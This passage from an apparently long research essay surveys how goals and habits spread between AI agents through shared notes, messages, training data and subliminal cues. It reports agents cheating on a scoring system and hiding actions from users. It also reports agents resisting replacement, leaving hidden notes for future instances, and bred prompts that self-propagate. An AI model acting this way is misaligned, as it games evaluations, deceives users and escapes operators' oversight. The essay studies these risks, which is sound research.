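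The new agent did not need the notes to acquire its goal, because OpenAI had given both agents the same task. Many agents on the board were in a similar position. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) were ones that OpenAI had never seen a model solve, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with apparently impossible tasks shared a reason to look for ways to cheat before they read anything from one another.

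The reasons agents gave for joining the attack fit this explanation. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get access to the scoring system or information about it | 97 |
| To find a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
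| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The first two reasons concern the agents' own tasks. The notes mostly seem to have given these agents a new way to pursue a goal they already had. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and warn that the model they used for analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

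Some agents did put the group ahead of themselves. One promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but it appears to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Agents in this position often believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Wijk and colleagues also point out that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and that OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings. If so, the agents already had a habit of cooperating, and the notes led them to use it in a new way.

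Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. One agent that did not join concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and decided to avoid it.

The clearest sign of a practice passing through notes was a minor one, the spread of personal mailboxes. Two agents separately thought of making a folder where others could leave them messages. Later, another agent looked at one of these mailboxes, decided to follow the new convention, and made its own. Agents also developed a way of signing messages to prove who had sent them. A later group that rediscovered the board after 13 July adopted this method from the messages there. Agents could pick up these habits without ever having direct contact with the agents that invented them.

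### What deleting the notes would show

In Das and colleagues' experiment, nobody had changed the second agent's weights, so its tendency depended on the model and its memory together. Deleting the note should therefore make the agent behave like the neutral control, but only if the operator deletes every copy.

A later session may have paraphrased the note, included it in a summary or saved it to a file. If the behaviour continues after the operator deletes one copy, they should look for others before concluding that it comes from the weights.

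Deleting a note can show that it causes a behaviour, but not whether the reader has adopted the author's goal or is only following an instruction. A reader that had adopted the goal should also pursue it in situations that the note doesn't mention. For example, an agent that reads "keep a backup copy of this assistant running" might also argue against cuts to its hosting budget. Das and colleagues looked for only one action in each scenario, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

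They report some evidence about timing. An agent that understood and shared the goal would have reason to wait until the action could succeed. Second agents attempted the action in 72 per cent of runs when the opportunity was present, but also in 32 per cent when it was absent or the circumstances were unsuitable. In the harmful scenarios, the rates were 69 and 47 per cent. Many of these agents seem to have carried out an instruction without much regard for its purpose.

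In 53 per cent of successful runs with an explicitly planted goal, the second agent did not reveal the action to the user. This secrecy is weaker evidence that it shared the first agent's aims, because some of the notes told it to keep quiet and it may only have been following another instruction.

On this evidence, the second agents look more like they were following an instruction than like they had taken on the first agent's values. But they were already disposed to trust what they found in their own memory, and deleting a harmful note would leave them just as ready to trust the next one.

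During the events at OpenAI, the company unintentionally ran something close to a deletion test. Agents had begun leaving notes in the package service during training in May, when one wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old notes. Within two days, agents had found another way to leave notes and built a new board. The habit of leaving notes therefore did not depend on the old ones.

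OpenAI attributes the habit at least partly to model weights. The model behind most of the July activity was being trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, became much more common.

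The circumstances alone might also explain the notes, since the July agents again had impossible tasks and a shared service. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks and an empty service to a model that had never trained alongside such a board. If that model also left notes, the habit would not depend on the earlier training. If it didn't, a practice that began as text in a shared store had probably become part of the later model's weights.

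## Messages between unrelated agents

An agent can also influence another agent by sending it a message, even if the two share neither weights nor stored notes. This requires no training, and the two agents may belong to different companies. The evidence is hard to interpret because a message can spread from agent to agent without changing any agent's goals.

### Copying, persuasion and hidden cues

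Suppose the assistant that values its own continued operation sends another company's scheduling agent a message that ends with a request to forward it to every contact. If the scheduling agent complies, the text has spread by *self-copying*, even if that agent has no goal of keeping any assistant online.

The message might instead argue that replacing a working assistant harms its users. If the scheduling agent later raises the same concern about a different assistant, in its own words, the disposition has passed by *persuasion*.

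A message about delivery dates could also contain *hidden cues*, which are words or numbers that happen to make the scheduling agent's model favour keeping assistants online. A person who read the message would find nothing in it about assistants.

Each mechanism needs its own test. An experimenter can detect self-copying by comparing the wording of successive messages, and persuasion by asking the receiver about situations the message did not mention. Detecting hidden cues requires comparing the receiver with another that read a similar message containing different words or numbers.

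In 2024 several groups built prompts that spread from one AI system to another. Stav Cohen and colleagues called theirs an AI worm, and Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari called theirs prompt infection. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the systems' software copied the prompts, so no agent had to be persuaded of anything.

### Ideas bred to spread in a coding team

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether persuasion through ordinary messages could also spread a goal. They had a language model, Kimi K2.5, revise a pool of system prompts and kept the versions that spread best, typically repeating this for nine rounds. Because the results describe prompts selected for how well they spread, they can't be used to estimate how often an agent's ordinary opinions would spread.

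In the first experiment, a team of six agents worked through a shared queue of programming tasks. Five had ordinary instructions. The sixth had one of the bred prompts and could only send messages. Each prompt promoted the welfare of AI systems, the welfare of whales, the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany), or the dominance of AI systems over people. The researchers classed the two welfare ideologies as benign and the other two as misaligned.

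At the end of each run, the software warned the agents that they were about to lose their context and gave them one more turn to write in their private memory files. Another model then scored each file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored 3, which meant its notes clearly advocated the ideology. This strict standard misses an agent that adopts an idea without recording it. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 did not record the AI welfare ideology in its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to its limited abilities.

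DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. The benign ideologies spread more widely. In one team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the whale prompt led agents whose instructions were ordinary to start writing software for translating whale calls and to recruit one another to the project. GPT-5.4 agents recorded arguments for protecting machines from having their memories erased.

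Some of the agents also acted on the misaligned ideologies. Gemini 3 Flash agents that had adopted AI supremacy wrote scripts to keep its slogans on the shared machine and often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Only 1 of 20 trials had an agent go as far as sending requests to the cloud platform that hosted the machine.

### Infection per hop

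An experiment with a team of six agents can't show whether an idea would spread far, because the agent that first had it keeps sending messages throughout. The experiment with paired agents tests this better, because the software wiped their contexts between meetings, so an idea could persist only in their files.

At each hop, the researchers split a fixed number of meetings among the newest carriers and measured the share of fresh agents that became carriers. With ten meetings and two carriers, each carrier met five fresh agents. If five of the ten fresh agents became carriers, the infection rate for that hop was 50 per cent, and each new carrier met two fresh agents at the next hop.

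This rate is the $p$ in the rule that each carrier must meet more than $1/p$ others for an idea to spread. One group of messages asked for an action instead of promoting an ideology. There were four such actions: creating a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly marking a programmer's saved files, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. About 88 per cent of carriers kept the message in the file that the software loaded into their system prompt, and they passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings. The other 12 per cent kept it in an ordinary file and passed it on in 17 per cent of meetings. The average is about 50 per cent, so each carrier would have to meet more than two fresh agents for the message to spread.

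This calculation works only if $p$ stays the same from hop to hop. For the action messages, the rate was nearly constant, falling slightly at the second hop and then levelling off. The calculation also applies only to the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again immune, and deleted the message from its own instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, although neither had adopted AI supremacy in the coding team. The two experiments differed in both content and setting, so they don't show which made GPT-5.4 more vulnerable in the chain.

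### Why messages drift

Ideologies changed more than requests for actions as they moved along the chain. One reason was that each fresh agent already had a file of default instructions, copied from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite this file, so they added the new idea to it, which mixed the two. A message about the superiority of AI eventually became an offer to write monitoring scripts while waiting for human instructions. The agents that passed it on also described themselves as resourceful and direct, traits that came from the OpenClaw file.

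The other reason was that each agent retold the ideology in its own words, usually more briefly and in a form that other agents would find easier to accept. Agents dropped the rights from an appeal for AI rights and kept only the practice of treating the next agent as real.

If each retelling preserved 80 per cent of a message, ten retellings would leave $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. If agents copied the text exactly, nothing would be lost. Without any hint from the researchers, the breeding process produced messages that used this solution. The ideologies that survived many hops included instructions to copy at least part of the text word for word. Gemini 3 Flash would often replace its default instructions with the whole message. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less readily, so messages bred on it included instructions to create separate files instead.

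The most durable messages therefore combined persuasion with self-copying. The receiver had to be willing to keep the text, but after that the idea's survival no longer depended on how well the receiver had understood it. So a long chain of faithful copies is weak evidence that each agent in it held the ideology.

Copying was accurate but not perfect, so selection could act on the differences between copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action messages for 20 hops, deleting everything between hops except the file loaded into the system prompt. All four messages survived. Two stayed nearly unchanged, while the cryptocurrency and installation messages accumulated changes. In tests of 50 new meetings each, some surviving versions spread better than the originals. One successful change replaced an order to act immediately with a polite suggestion, and another added a growing list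 of the agents that had already passed the message on. Hintze's weight files could not have improved this way because they were copied exactly.

### What stopped the spread

Harmful content generally spread less well than benign content. No misaligned ideology spread between Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. A message asking agents to send out secrets failed completely on the same model but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. Harmful actions could still spread if the message presented them as useful. A request to delete files succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 when it described the deletion as routine cleaning of a shared computer.

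The agents' circumstances mattered too:

- Agents whose instructions were blank were more susceptible than agents with the OpenClaw defaults.
- Agents with programming tasks spread the messages less, mostly because carriers became absorbed in the work and forgot to mention them.
- Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted other agents less, which lowered the infection rate considerably.
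- A distinct personality gave no reliable protection. An agent with instructions to talk like a pirate accepted the installation message in pirate language.

A short warning worked best. The researchers added a paragraph to the default instructions saying that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that an agent should refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. This stopped the action messages completely. Some agents with the warning also persuaded carriers to delete the message from their own files.

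Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to breed messages that could overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 messages, none had travelled beyond one hop. The warning probably works so well because every successful message had to contain an open request to be passed on, and the warning describes that request. It would be less likely to help against an influence that involves no such request.

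The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. Breeding one takes considerable effort, it may not work on other models, and an attacker who has reached one agent in a team can usually damage the shared machine without converting the others. They expect the risk to grow if companies give important permissions to agents that outsiders can reach only through other agents. An infection would also be hard to remove from a large network, because any remaining carriers could reinfect agents that had been reset.

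### Subliminal prompting

A message's wording can influence an agent separately from its argument. When Papadopoulos and colleagues shifted the internal activity of two open models towards the mystical style common in their bred prompts, the models contacted other agents more often. But the prompts in that style may also have contained stronger appeals to share, so the style itself may not have been the cause.

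A cleaner test uses text unrelated to the trait. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied *subliminal prompting*, in which an apparently irrelevant number or word makes a model favour something. This resembles the hidden transfer that occurs in training, but the number or word acts through the context, without changing the weights.

The researchers connected six agents in a line, all running Qwen2.5-7B. The first agent was instructed in its system prompt to love a particular three-digit number, and the user asked it to spread this love to the next agent. The other five had ordinary instructions. For each of ten animals, the researchers had tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and chosen the ten that most increased the model's preference for that animal. For lions, one of these was 613. After each conversation, they asked every agent about its favourite animal 200 times.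 They discarded conversations that mentioned the animal, which were under 1 per cent of the total.

Talking about any number changed the agents' answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents named the animal after conversations about the chosen numbers than after those about random ones.

| Animal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
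|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The effect mostly weakened with distance. Of the ten animals, it was statistically significant for six at the fourth agent, five at the fifth and three at the sixth. Letting replies travel back up the line made no significant difference, and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

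These ratios don't show how rarely agents named some of the animals. With the strongest number, the first agent named lions about 1,386 times as often as the model did before any conversation. Since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, the original rate must have been below 0.08 per cent. The sixth agent named lions 3.1 times as often as the original rate on average, so the preference did reach it, but lions still made up less than 0.25 per cent of its answers.

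Weckbecker and colleagues also tested whether numbers could make agents less truthful. They used a line of three agents and 684 multiple-choice questions based on common misconceptions. The model answered 78.7 per cent correctly with an ordinary prompt and no conversation, and 63.4 per cent correctly with a prompt that openly asked for misaligned behaviour.

| Agent | After the ten "deceitful" numbers | After the ten "truthful" numbers |
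|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| Second | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| Third | 73.8% | 74.2% |

The differences are statistically significant, but the choice of number changed the third agent's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Having any conversation about a number had a much larger effect. The preprint's subtitle mentions viral misalignment, but the version of *Thought Virus* on the site of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, refers to spreading subliminal biases, which describes the results better.

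Only part of this influence was hidden. The agents openly discussed their love of a number, and each had to repeat this for the animal preference to keep spreading. A monitor could notice an odd enthusiasm for 613 without knowing it was linked to lions. The link between number and animal is also specific to each model, so an agent running a different model might pass on the number without acquiring the preference.

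Hidden cues can be far stronger when someone designs the whole message. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) placed a six-sentence story about a walk before the question of whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94 per cent probability after the original story. They then generated several paraphrases of each sentence and chose among them to build a new version of the story, after which the model answered "yes" with 99.93 per cent probability.

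They found that the effects of the paraphrases roughly add up:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the version chosen for sentence $i$, $\beta_i$ is its effect, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. In the example, the left side rose from about −2.8 to 7.3, an average of 1.7 per sentence, so each choice multiplied the odds of "yes" by a little over five on average. In other settings the researchers used lists of animals, spelling mistakes or technical data as cues. Many cues that worked on one model also worked on others.

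These experiments used single prompts, and the researchers needed thousands of trial prompts to learn which cues to combine. An agent that received such a message and answered normally would not reproduce the message's exact pattern of paraphrases. The cues might therefore change the receiver's answer considerably but not spread to a third agent.

### Contagion in games

Agents may also change because of how others treat them. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which players gain by betraying others but do better as a group if everyone cooperates. Three agents played five rounds, and in each round they talked and then chose whether to cooperate.

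In the *uniform* games, all three agents had a default system prompt that described them as competitive players. In the *mixed* games, one had the default prompt, one was told to value cooperation, and one was told that it could lie and should not value the others' well-being. Before and after each game, the researchers asked the default player up to 1,000 yes-or-no questions about each of 12 traits. The table gives the change in its score on two of the traits, in percentage points.

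| Model | Agreeableness, uniform | Agreeableness, mixed | "Ends justify means", uniform | "Ends justify means", mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +19 | +28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −17 | −32 | +10 | +31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +4 | +3 | −7 | −7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

No player in the uniform games started with a malicious prompt, so these games can serve as a neutral comparison. DeepSeek and Llama became more antisocial even there, so competition alone must have caused part of the change. Subtracting the uniform result from the mixed one gives a transfer effect on "ends justify means" of 21 points for Llama, 9 for DeepSeek, and close to zero for Qwen and gpt-oss. The mixed games also included a cooperative player, which may have reduced the malicious player's effect.

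Contagion was therefore clear in two of the four models. The affected agents tended to agree with antisocial statements while the game was still in their context, which may not predict how they would behave in later work.

Chang and colleagues also tried to prevent the change. Repeating the system prompt before every turn made the change larger, perhaps because that prompt told the agent to be competitive. With the repeated prompt, DeepSeek's score on "ends justify means" rose by 36 points. When they added statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness, the score rose by only 1 point. Llama's score still rose by 20 points with the same addition.

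Agents also change their actions in response to one another without acquiring any new disposition. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) reports that agents imitated the players they could observe in five games and did the opposite in a sixth, which rewarded doing something different. An agent that wants a high score would behave in both ways, so imitation during a game is weak evidence that an agent has adopted another player's goals.

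### How many peers it takes

The rule of $1/p$ contacts treats every meeting as a separate chance to pass on an idea. An agent might instead ignore a claim from one peer and accept it once several agree. Sociologists call this *complex contagion*, and the $1/p$ rule does not apply to it.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told an agent that some number of its ten peers had accepted a prediction about the next day's temperature in Boston, then recorded the probability that it would accept the prediction too. As the number of peers increased, the probability stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. They defined the *threshold* as the number of peers at which the probability reached 50 per cent.

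The small model Mistral-7B had an acceptance threshold of 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one. Qwen2.5-3B needed 3 expert peers to accept a plausible prediction, but 9.4 unreliable ones. Agents with trusting enough personalities accepted almost anything from a single peer, while sceptical ones never accepted the claim.

With a threshold of three, a carrier could meet any number of isolated agents without converting any. The arrangement of contacts then matters as much as their number. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 Qwen agents in two kinds of network with the same number of connections per agent. The belief reached 67 per cent of agents on average in the clustered network, where an agent's neighbours were often connected to each other, and 43 per cent in a nearly random one. A belief that needs several supporters around the same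 agent benefits from local contacts, which hindered the pathogen in Woodruff and Best's model.

They also found *hysteresis*, meaning that the state of the group depended on its history. They gradually added agents that would never give up the belief until the whole group had accepted it, then gradually removed them. The remaining agents still held the belief after all the permanent believers were gone. The difference between adding and removing these agents was largest for implausible claims, which were hard to establish but nearly as hard to remove as plausible ones. If dispositions behave in the same way, removing the agent that introduced a goal would not be enough to remove the goal from a group that had adopted it.

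There are good reasons to doubt that they do. The agents exchanged only counts of how many peers agreed, not arguments, and the claim in question was a weather forecast rather than a goal. The standard system prompt also described agents as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless it is clearly false, so the threshold came partly from the prompt. The same patterns appeared with Mistral and with predictions of commuting times, but those tests used the same kind of prompt.

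In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), fifty agents running Llama 3.2 exchanged written reasons as they discussed four political topics for ten rounds. Up to ten of the agents held a fixed extreme opinion. On a scale from −2 to 2, ten fixed agents moved the others by 1.49 to 1.92 points. But on three of the topics, opinions also moved by 0.66 to 0.78 points in the same direction when there were no fixed agents. Subtracting this drift still leaves a large effect of 1.1 to 1.5 points. With only two fixed agents, opinions on climate change moved less than they did with none.

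An agent's position in a network can matter more than the number of biased agents. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a bias planted in a central agent spread to the agents around it and persisted in the central agent's later decisions. Planting the bias in one to three of the outer agents hardly changed the central agent's final decision. The study also suggests that an agent may resist an openly stated bias but miss the same bias after other agents have paraphrased it. If so, retelling an ideology could make it harder to notice as well as weaker.

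Reading the messages may not reveal such changes. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracked beliefs in networks of 18 to 42 agents and found that many shifts did not show in what the agents wrote. The experiments used only two random seeds, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### Moltbook

At its peak, Moltbook had tens of thousands of agents. To estimate how well a self-spreading idea might do there, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private imitation of the site. An agent read a post designed to spread, its context was cleared, and then it could write its own post. Some posts converted an agent, but the post that agent wrote always contained too much about other topics to convert the next one. The researchers had moderate success only when an installation script directly overwrote the agent's instructions. In that case, Gemini 3 Flash passed the message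 on about 60 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 5 per cent.

The researchers also searched 1.4 million real Moltbook posts, written up to 18 March 2026. About half mentioned a digital token that was the subject of a long spam campaign, so they removed those posts. A keyword search and a review by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the rest to about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed intended to spread themselves. They then looked for other posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

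The clearest attempt to spread an instruction between agents was an invitation to post in a community called m/askmoltys. It told agents to add the full invitation to all their future posts and to save this rule in memory. Seven accounts, probably all controlled by one person, wrote the great majority of the posts at matching intervals, which made the invitation seem to have spread widely. A few other agents did follow the instructions, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven accounts did. The researchers found no sign that the invitation had spread beyond one hop.

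A mock religion called Crustafarianism did somewhat better. One agent wrote most of its posts, but others stayed active briefly after that agent slowed down. People had also shared the religion elsewhere on the internet, so some new followers may have joined because their owners found it amusing. The religion's installation command replaced an agent's instructions with the religion's teachings, but other agents wrote fewer than ten posts containing the command.

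People therefore started or sustained much of what looked like contagion on Moltbook. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ning Li as similarly concluding that people with bots drove much of the apparently spontaneous behaviour across the site. They give no percentage, and it is rarely possible to tell from posts alone whether an owner told an agent what to write. Their search also began with explicit phrases such as requests to repost, so it could have missed ideas that spread through persuasion or hidden cues without such phrases.

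## Which routes are vertical and which are horizontal

Copied weights pass from parent to offspring, and a message on Moltbook passes between contemporaries. Most other transfers are harder to sort. The table below gives answers to the seven sorting questions for all six routes. E marks answers based on experiments or records of real systems, and R marks answers based on reasoning about how the route works.

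| Question | Copied weights | Fine-tuning and merging | Distillation | Other models' text, including hidden transfer | Shared memory | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a developer make the receiver from the source? | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | From its outputs, seldom from its weights (R) | From its outputs (R) | Sometimes (R) | Rarely (R) |
| Must the two share ancestry? | They always do (R) | They always do (R) | No (E) | Mostly, for hidden traits (E) | No (E) | Probably not (R) |
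| Weights or context? | Weights (R) | Weights (E) | Weights (E) | Weights, though a prompt may bring the trait out (E) | Context (E) | Context, then often files (E) |
| How faithful is the copy? | Exact unless compressed (E) | Depends on the disposition (E) | Partial (E) | Partial, sometimes a related trait instead (E) | The text is exact, the aim doubtful (E) | Drifts unless agents copy it word for word (E) |
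| Can the receiver reject it? | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) |
| Can the receiver pass it on? | Yes (R) | Yes (E) | Probably (R) | Yes, over ten generations (E) | The note lasts (E), and readers may rewrite it (R) | Yes, over 20 hops (E) |
| Copying or contact? | Copying (R) | Copying (R) | Training runs (R) | Training runs (R) | Either (R) | Contact (E) |

Nearly all the experiments behind the E answers used planted dispositions.

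### Testing a simple classification

Copying and fine-tuning are vertical by definition because the receiver starts with the source's weights. They still count as vertical if the two systems then run side by side for years.

A merge is also vertical, with several parents, if the merged model counts as new. But suppose a company averages another firm's model into the one behind its support assistant, and deploys the merged model under the old name. If this is still the same assistant, it has acquired a disposition horizontally, from a contemporary, much as a bacterium acquires a gene from its neighbour.

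Distillation is even harder to classify, because the same training can be seen as making a new model or as altering an existing one with an unrelated model's outputs. The first might be called vertical or oblique, and the second horizontal. For example, a developer might train version 3 of a chat model on a rival model's answers and save the result. If the developer names the result version 4, it counts as a new model, but if it replaces version 3 under the same name, it counts as a change to an existing one.

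Every saved change of weights is therefore better treated as a new model, since version 3 still exists and anyone with the file can run it. A distilled model can then have two parents, one that supplied its starting weights and one that supplied its training data. "Vertical" seems right when a student starts from random weights and learns from a single teacher, as in Hintze's test, because the teacher is the only possible parent. "Oblique" fits better when a student starts from its own developer's base model and learns from text produced by a rival's model. Under this rule, distillation is never horizontal unless the individual is something other than a set of weights.

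Hidden transfer works mainly between models with related weights. The owl teacher and its student were siblings rather than parent and child, because both were trained from the same base model. Their transfer could be called oblique or horizontal, depending on whether siblings trained one after the other count as the same generation. Neither term conveys that transfer is mainly limited to related models, which matters more to an investigator than the choice of term.

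Messages between agents of different companies are horizontal. But an agent can also create the agent it writes to. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that modern agents often delegate tasks to sub-agents. Suppose an assistant starts a sub-agent and mentions in the sub-agent's instructions how much users depend on the assistant staying online. That information passes from a parent to an agent the parent made, even if both run on weights from elsewhere.

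Stored notes can be a vertical or a horizontal route, because the same note can reach a later session of the same assistant, a replacement model, or another team's agent with access to the same folder.

### What counts as one individual

Suppose a company runs its assistant on model A, and the assistant writes in its memory file that its continued operation matters to its users. In March the company switches to model B and keeps the file. By April, the assistant is finding reasons to delay the next switch.

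Das and colleagues tested handovers like this one to later models from the same family, to more capable models from another laboratory, and from an open-weight model to models with stronger safety training. Planted goals could pass to the successor. Whether the transfer is vertical depends on what "system" refers to.

| If the individual is | What happened in the example | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | Text from A changed how B behaves | Vertical if the developer made B from A, and otherwise oblique, or horizontal if B already existed beside A |
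| A running session | One session left text for a later one | Oblique or horizontal, and so was every earlier use of the file |
| The deployed agent with its notes | The agent kept its memory and changed its model | None, because only one individual was involved |
| A persona | B either took up A's character or only followed A's note | None if it took up the character, and otherwise as for weights |

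Under the first row, transmission can be vertical even if nothing passes through the weights. For example, a model can leave a note for its own descendant, much as a mother mouse can pass a tumour virus to her young in her milk.

Weights are easy to count, but they can be a poor guide to behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers denies that the model is the individual, partly because one model behaves so differently in different contexts. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss this objection in *Where is the Mind?*, their survey of which entities in a language model, if any, we should identify as minds. They add that the counting problem also arises for someone who regards such minds as a useful fiction. It certainly arises for someone who only wants to count carriers.

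Beckmann and Butlin think the *virtual instance*, meaning the model as it takes part in one conversation, is a stronger candidate for the individual than the hardware is. Hardware doesn't help to tell individuals apart, because a service may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

Their argument concerns what connects one moment of a conversation to the next. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results and uses them to predict later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction that follows 100 tokens draws on 64,000 of these results, each containing 128 numbers, for a total of about 8.2 million numbers. The link between moments is therefore much richer than the written transcript. A memory file preserves none of these results, so on this view April's session is a different individual from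 the one that wrote the note.

Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. A thread can continue when a service switches models halfway through a conversation. It is less clear that one could continue through a memory file, because a few notes preserve much less than a full conversation does.

**Agents with their notes.** According to eggsyntax's *Personality Self-Replicators*, a small set of text files defines an OpenClaw-style agent, which uses a language model to do its thinking. Such an agent is much easier to copy than a frontier model's weights. On this view, the company in the example gave the same assistant a new component. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability, supports a similar approach. It argues that an agent's identity does not depend on physical continuity, and it compares the problem to psychological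 accounts of personal identity.

Copying an agent creates a problem for this view. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) asks which of two copies of an agent is the original. If the company gave the memory file to two new assistants, they could not both be the old assistant, because they would be distinct from each other. At least one must be a new individual that got its disposition from the copied notes.

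**Personas.** Anthropic describes a language model as something like an actor or author that can simulate many characters, including the familiar assistant. If the individual is the character rather than the model, it can move between models. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* treats personas that lead users to recreate them elsewhere as individuals in this sense, because most large models could sustain such a persona once a user had adopted it. *persona self replication experiment* reports using fine-tuning, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, to move a persona from the weights where it first appeared to other models "with decent fidelity".

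If model B also took on A's tone, loyalties and habits, the persona may have carried over when the company switched models. If B only delayed its replacement, it was probably following a note, as the second agents in Das and colleagues' study seem to have done.

No single definition of the individual is correct for every purpose. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity in AI systems, warns that human concepts such as self and identity often fit these systems badly. For tracing a disposition, it is usually most useful to treat whatever an operator can change as the individual. An operator who can delete notes should count each agent together with its notes, and a developer who can withdraw a model should count the model's weights. Calling a transfer vertical means little without specifying what counts as the individual.

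The choice may also affect how agents behave. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* argues that an agent should consider where a memory came from and treat its own observations differently from an untrusted agent's claims. If model B regards A's note as its own memory, B has less reason to question the note. Das and colleagues suggest training agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to reconsider, which would in effect teach a successor to regard its predecessor as a different agent.

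### Mixed paths

A disposition can change routes as it spreads. Suppose a scheduling agent reads a message arguing that replacing a working assistant harms its users. It accepts the argument and saves it in its notes. For the next few months it gives advice based on those notes, and the developer collects the transcripts to train the next model. That model argues against replacing assistants even when its memory is empty, and so do the models that customers fine-tune from it.

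The disposition first spread horizontally, through messages. It then entered a new model through training data, and its spread was vertical from that point on. Using one name for both stages would hide the fact that the disposition became much harder to remove once it was in a model's weights rather than only in its context.

Researchers have tested most of the links separately.

| Link | Evidence |
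|---|---|
| A message gives an agent a disposition | Shown, with messages that researchers bred to spread |
| The agent saves it in a file that outlasts the session | Shown in the same experiments |
| A different model acts on the stored text | Shown, with goals planted by prompts |
| The agent's notes or transcripts enter training data | Plausible, since developers train on agents' work, but not shown for a disposition caught from a message |
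| Training on such text changes a model's weights | Shown for text from prompted or fine-tuned teachers, but not from agents that caught the disposition |
| Descendants inherit the change | Shown for some dispositions, such as backdoors, while refusals often weaken |

None of these experiments followed one disposition along the whole path. Multiplying their success rates wouldn't give a valid estimate of how likely the path is, because the experiments used different models and dispositions, and several used prompts or messages selected for success.

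The OpenAI agents whose training reinforced their habit of leaving notes come closest to a natural example, although they may not have originally learned the habit from another agent.

The link through training data deserves more tests, partly because it does not require any agent to intend it. In a team that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash told a teammate that their ideas about AI welfare would survive in future training data: "We are seeding the next generation of models." An agent that never thought about training could have the same effect by posting similar text in public.

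How much text this would take is uncertain. Gilestro mentions planted behaviours for which 250 documents were enough. If the same number were enough here, and a developer's filter removed 99 per cent of the relevant documents, agents would have to produce 25,000. A network of thousands of agents could do that quickly. But a general attitude would probably need more documents because, like refusal, it competes with text that teaches the opposite.

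Mixed paths can also run the other way, from weights to text. Das and colleagues cite a report that an early version of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes to future instances of itself. If training produced a tendency like this, it could spread through a shared memory to models of other families that had not inherited it.

### Two worked cases

The formula for counting carriers, $n' = n(s + bv + ch)$, shows why the mode affects what an operator should do. The two cases below are invented, and each starts with 200 carriers.

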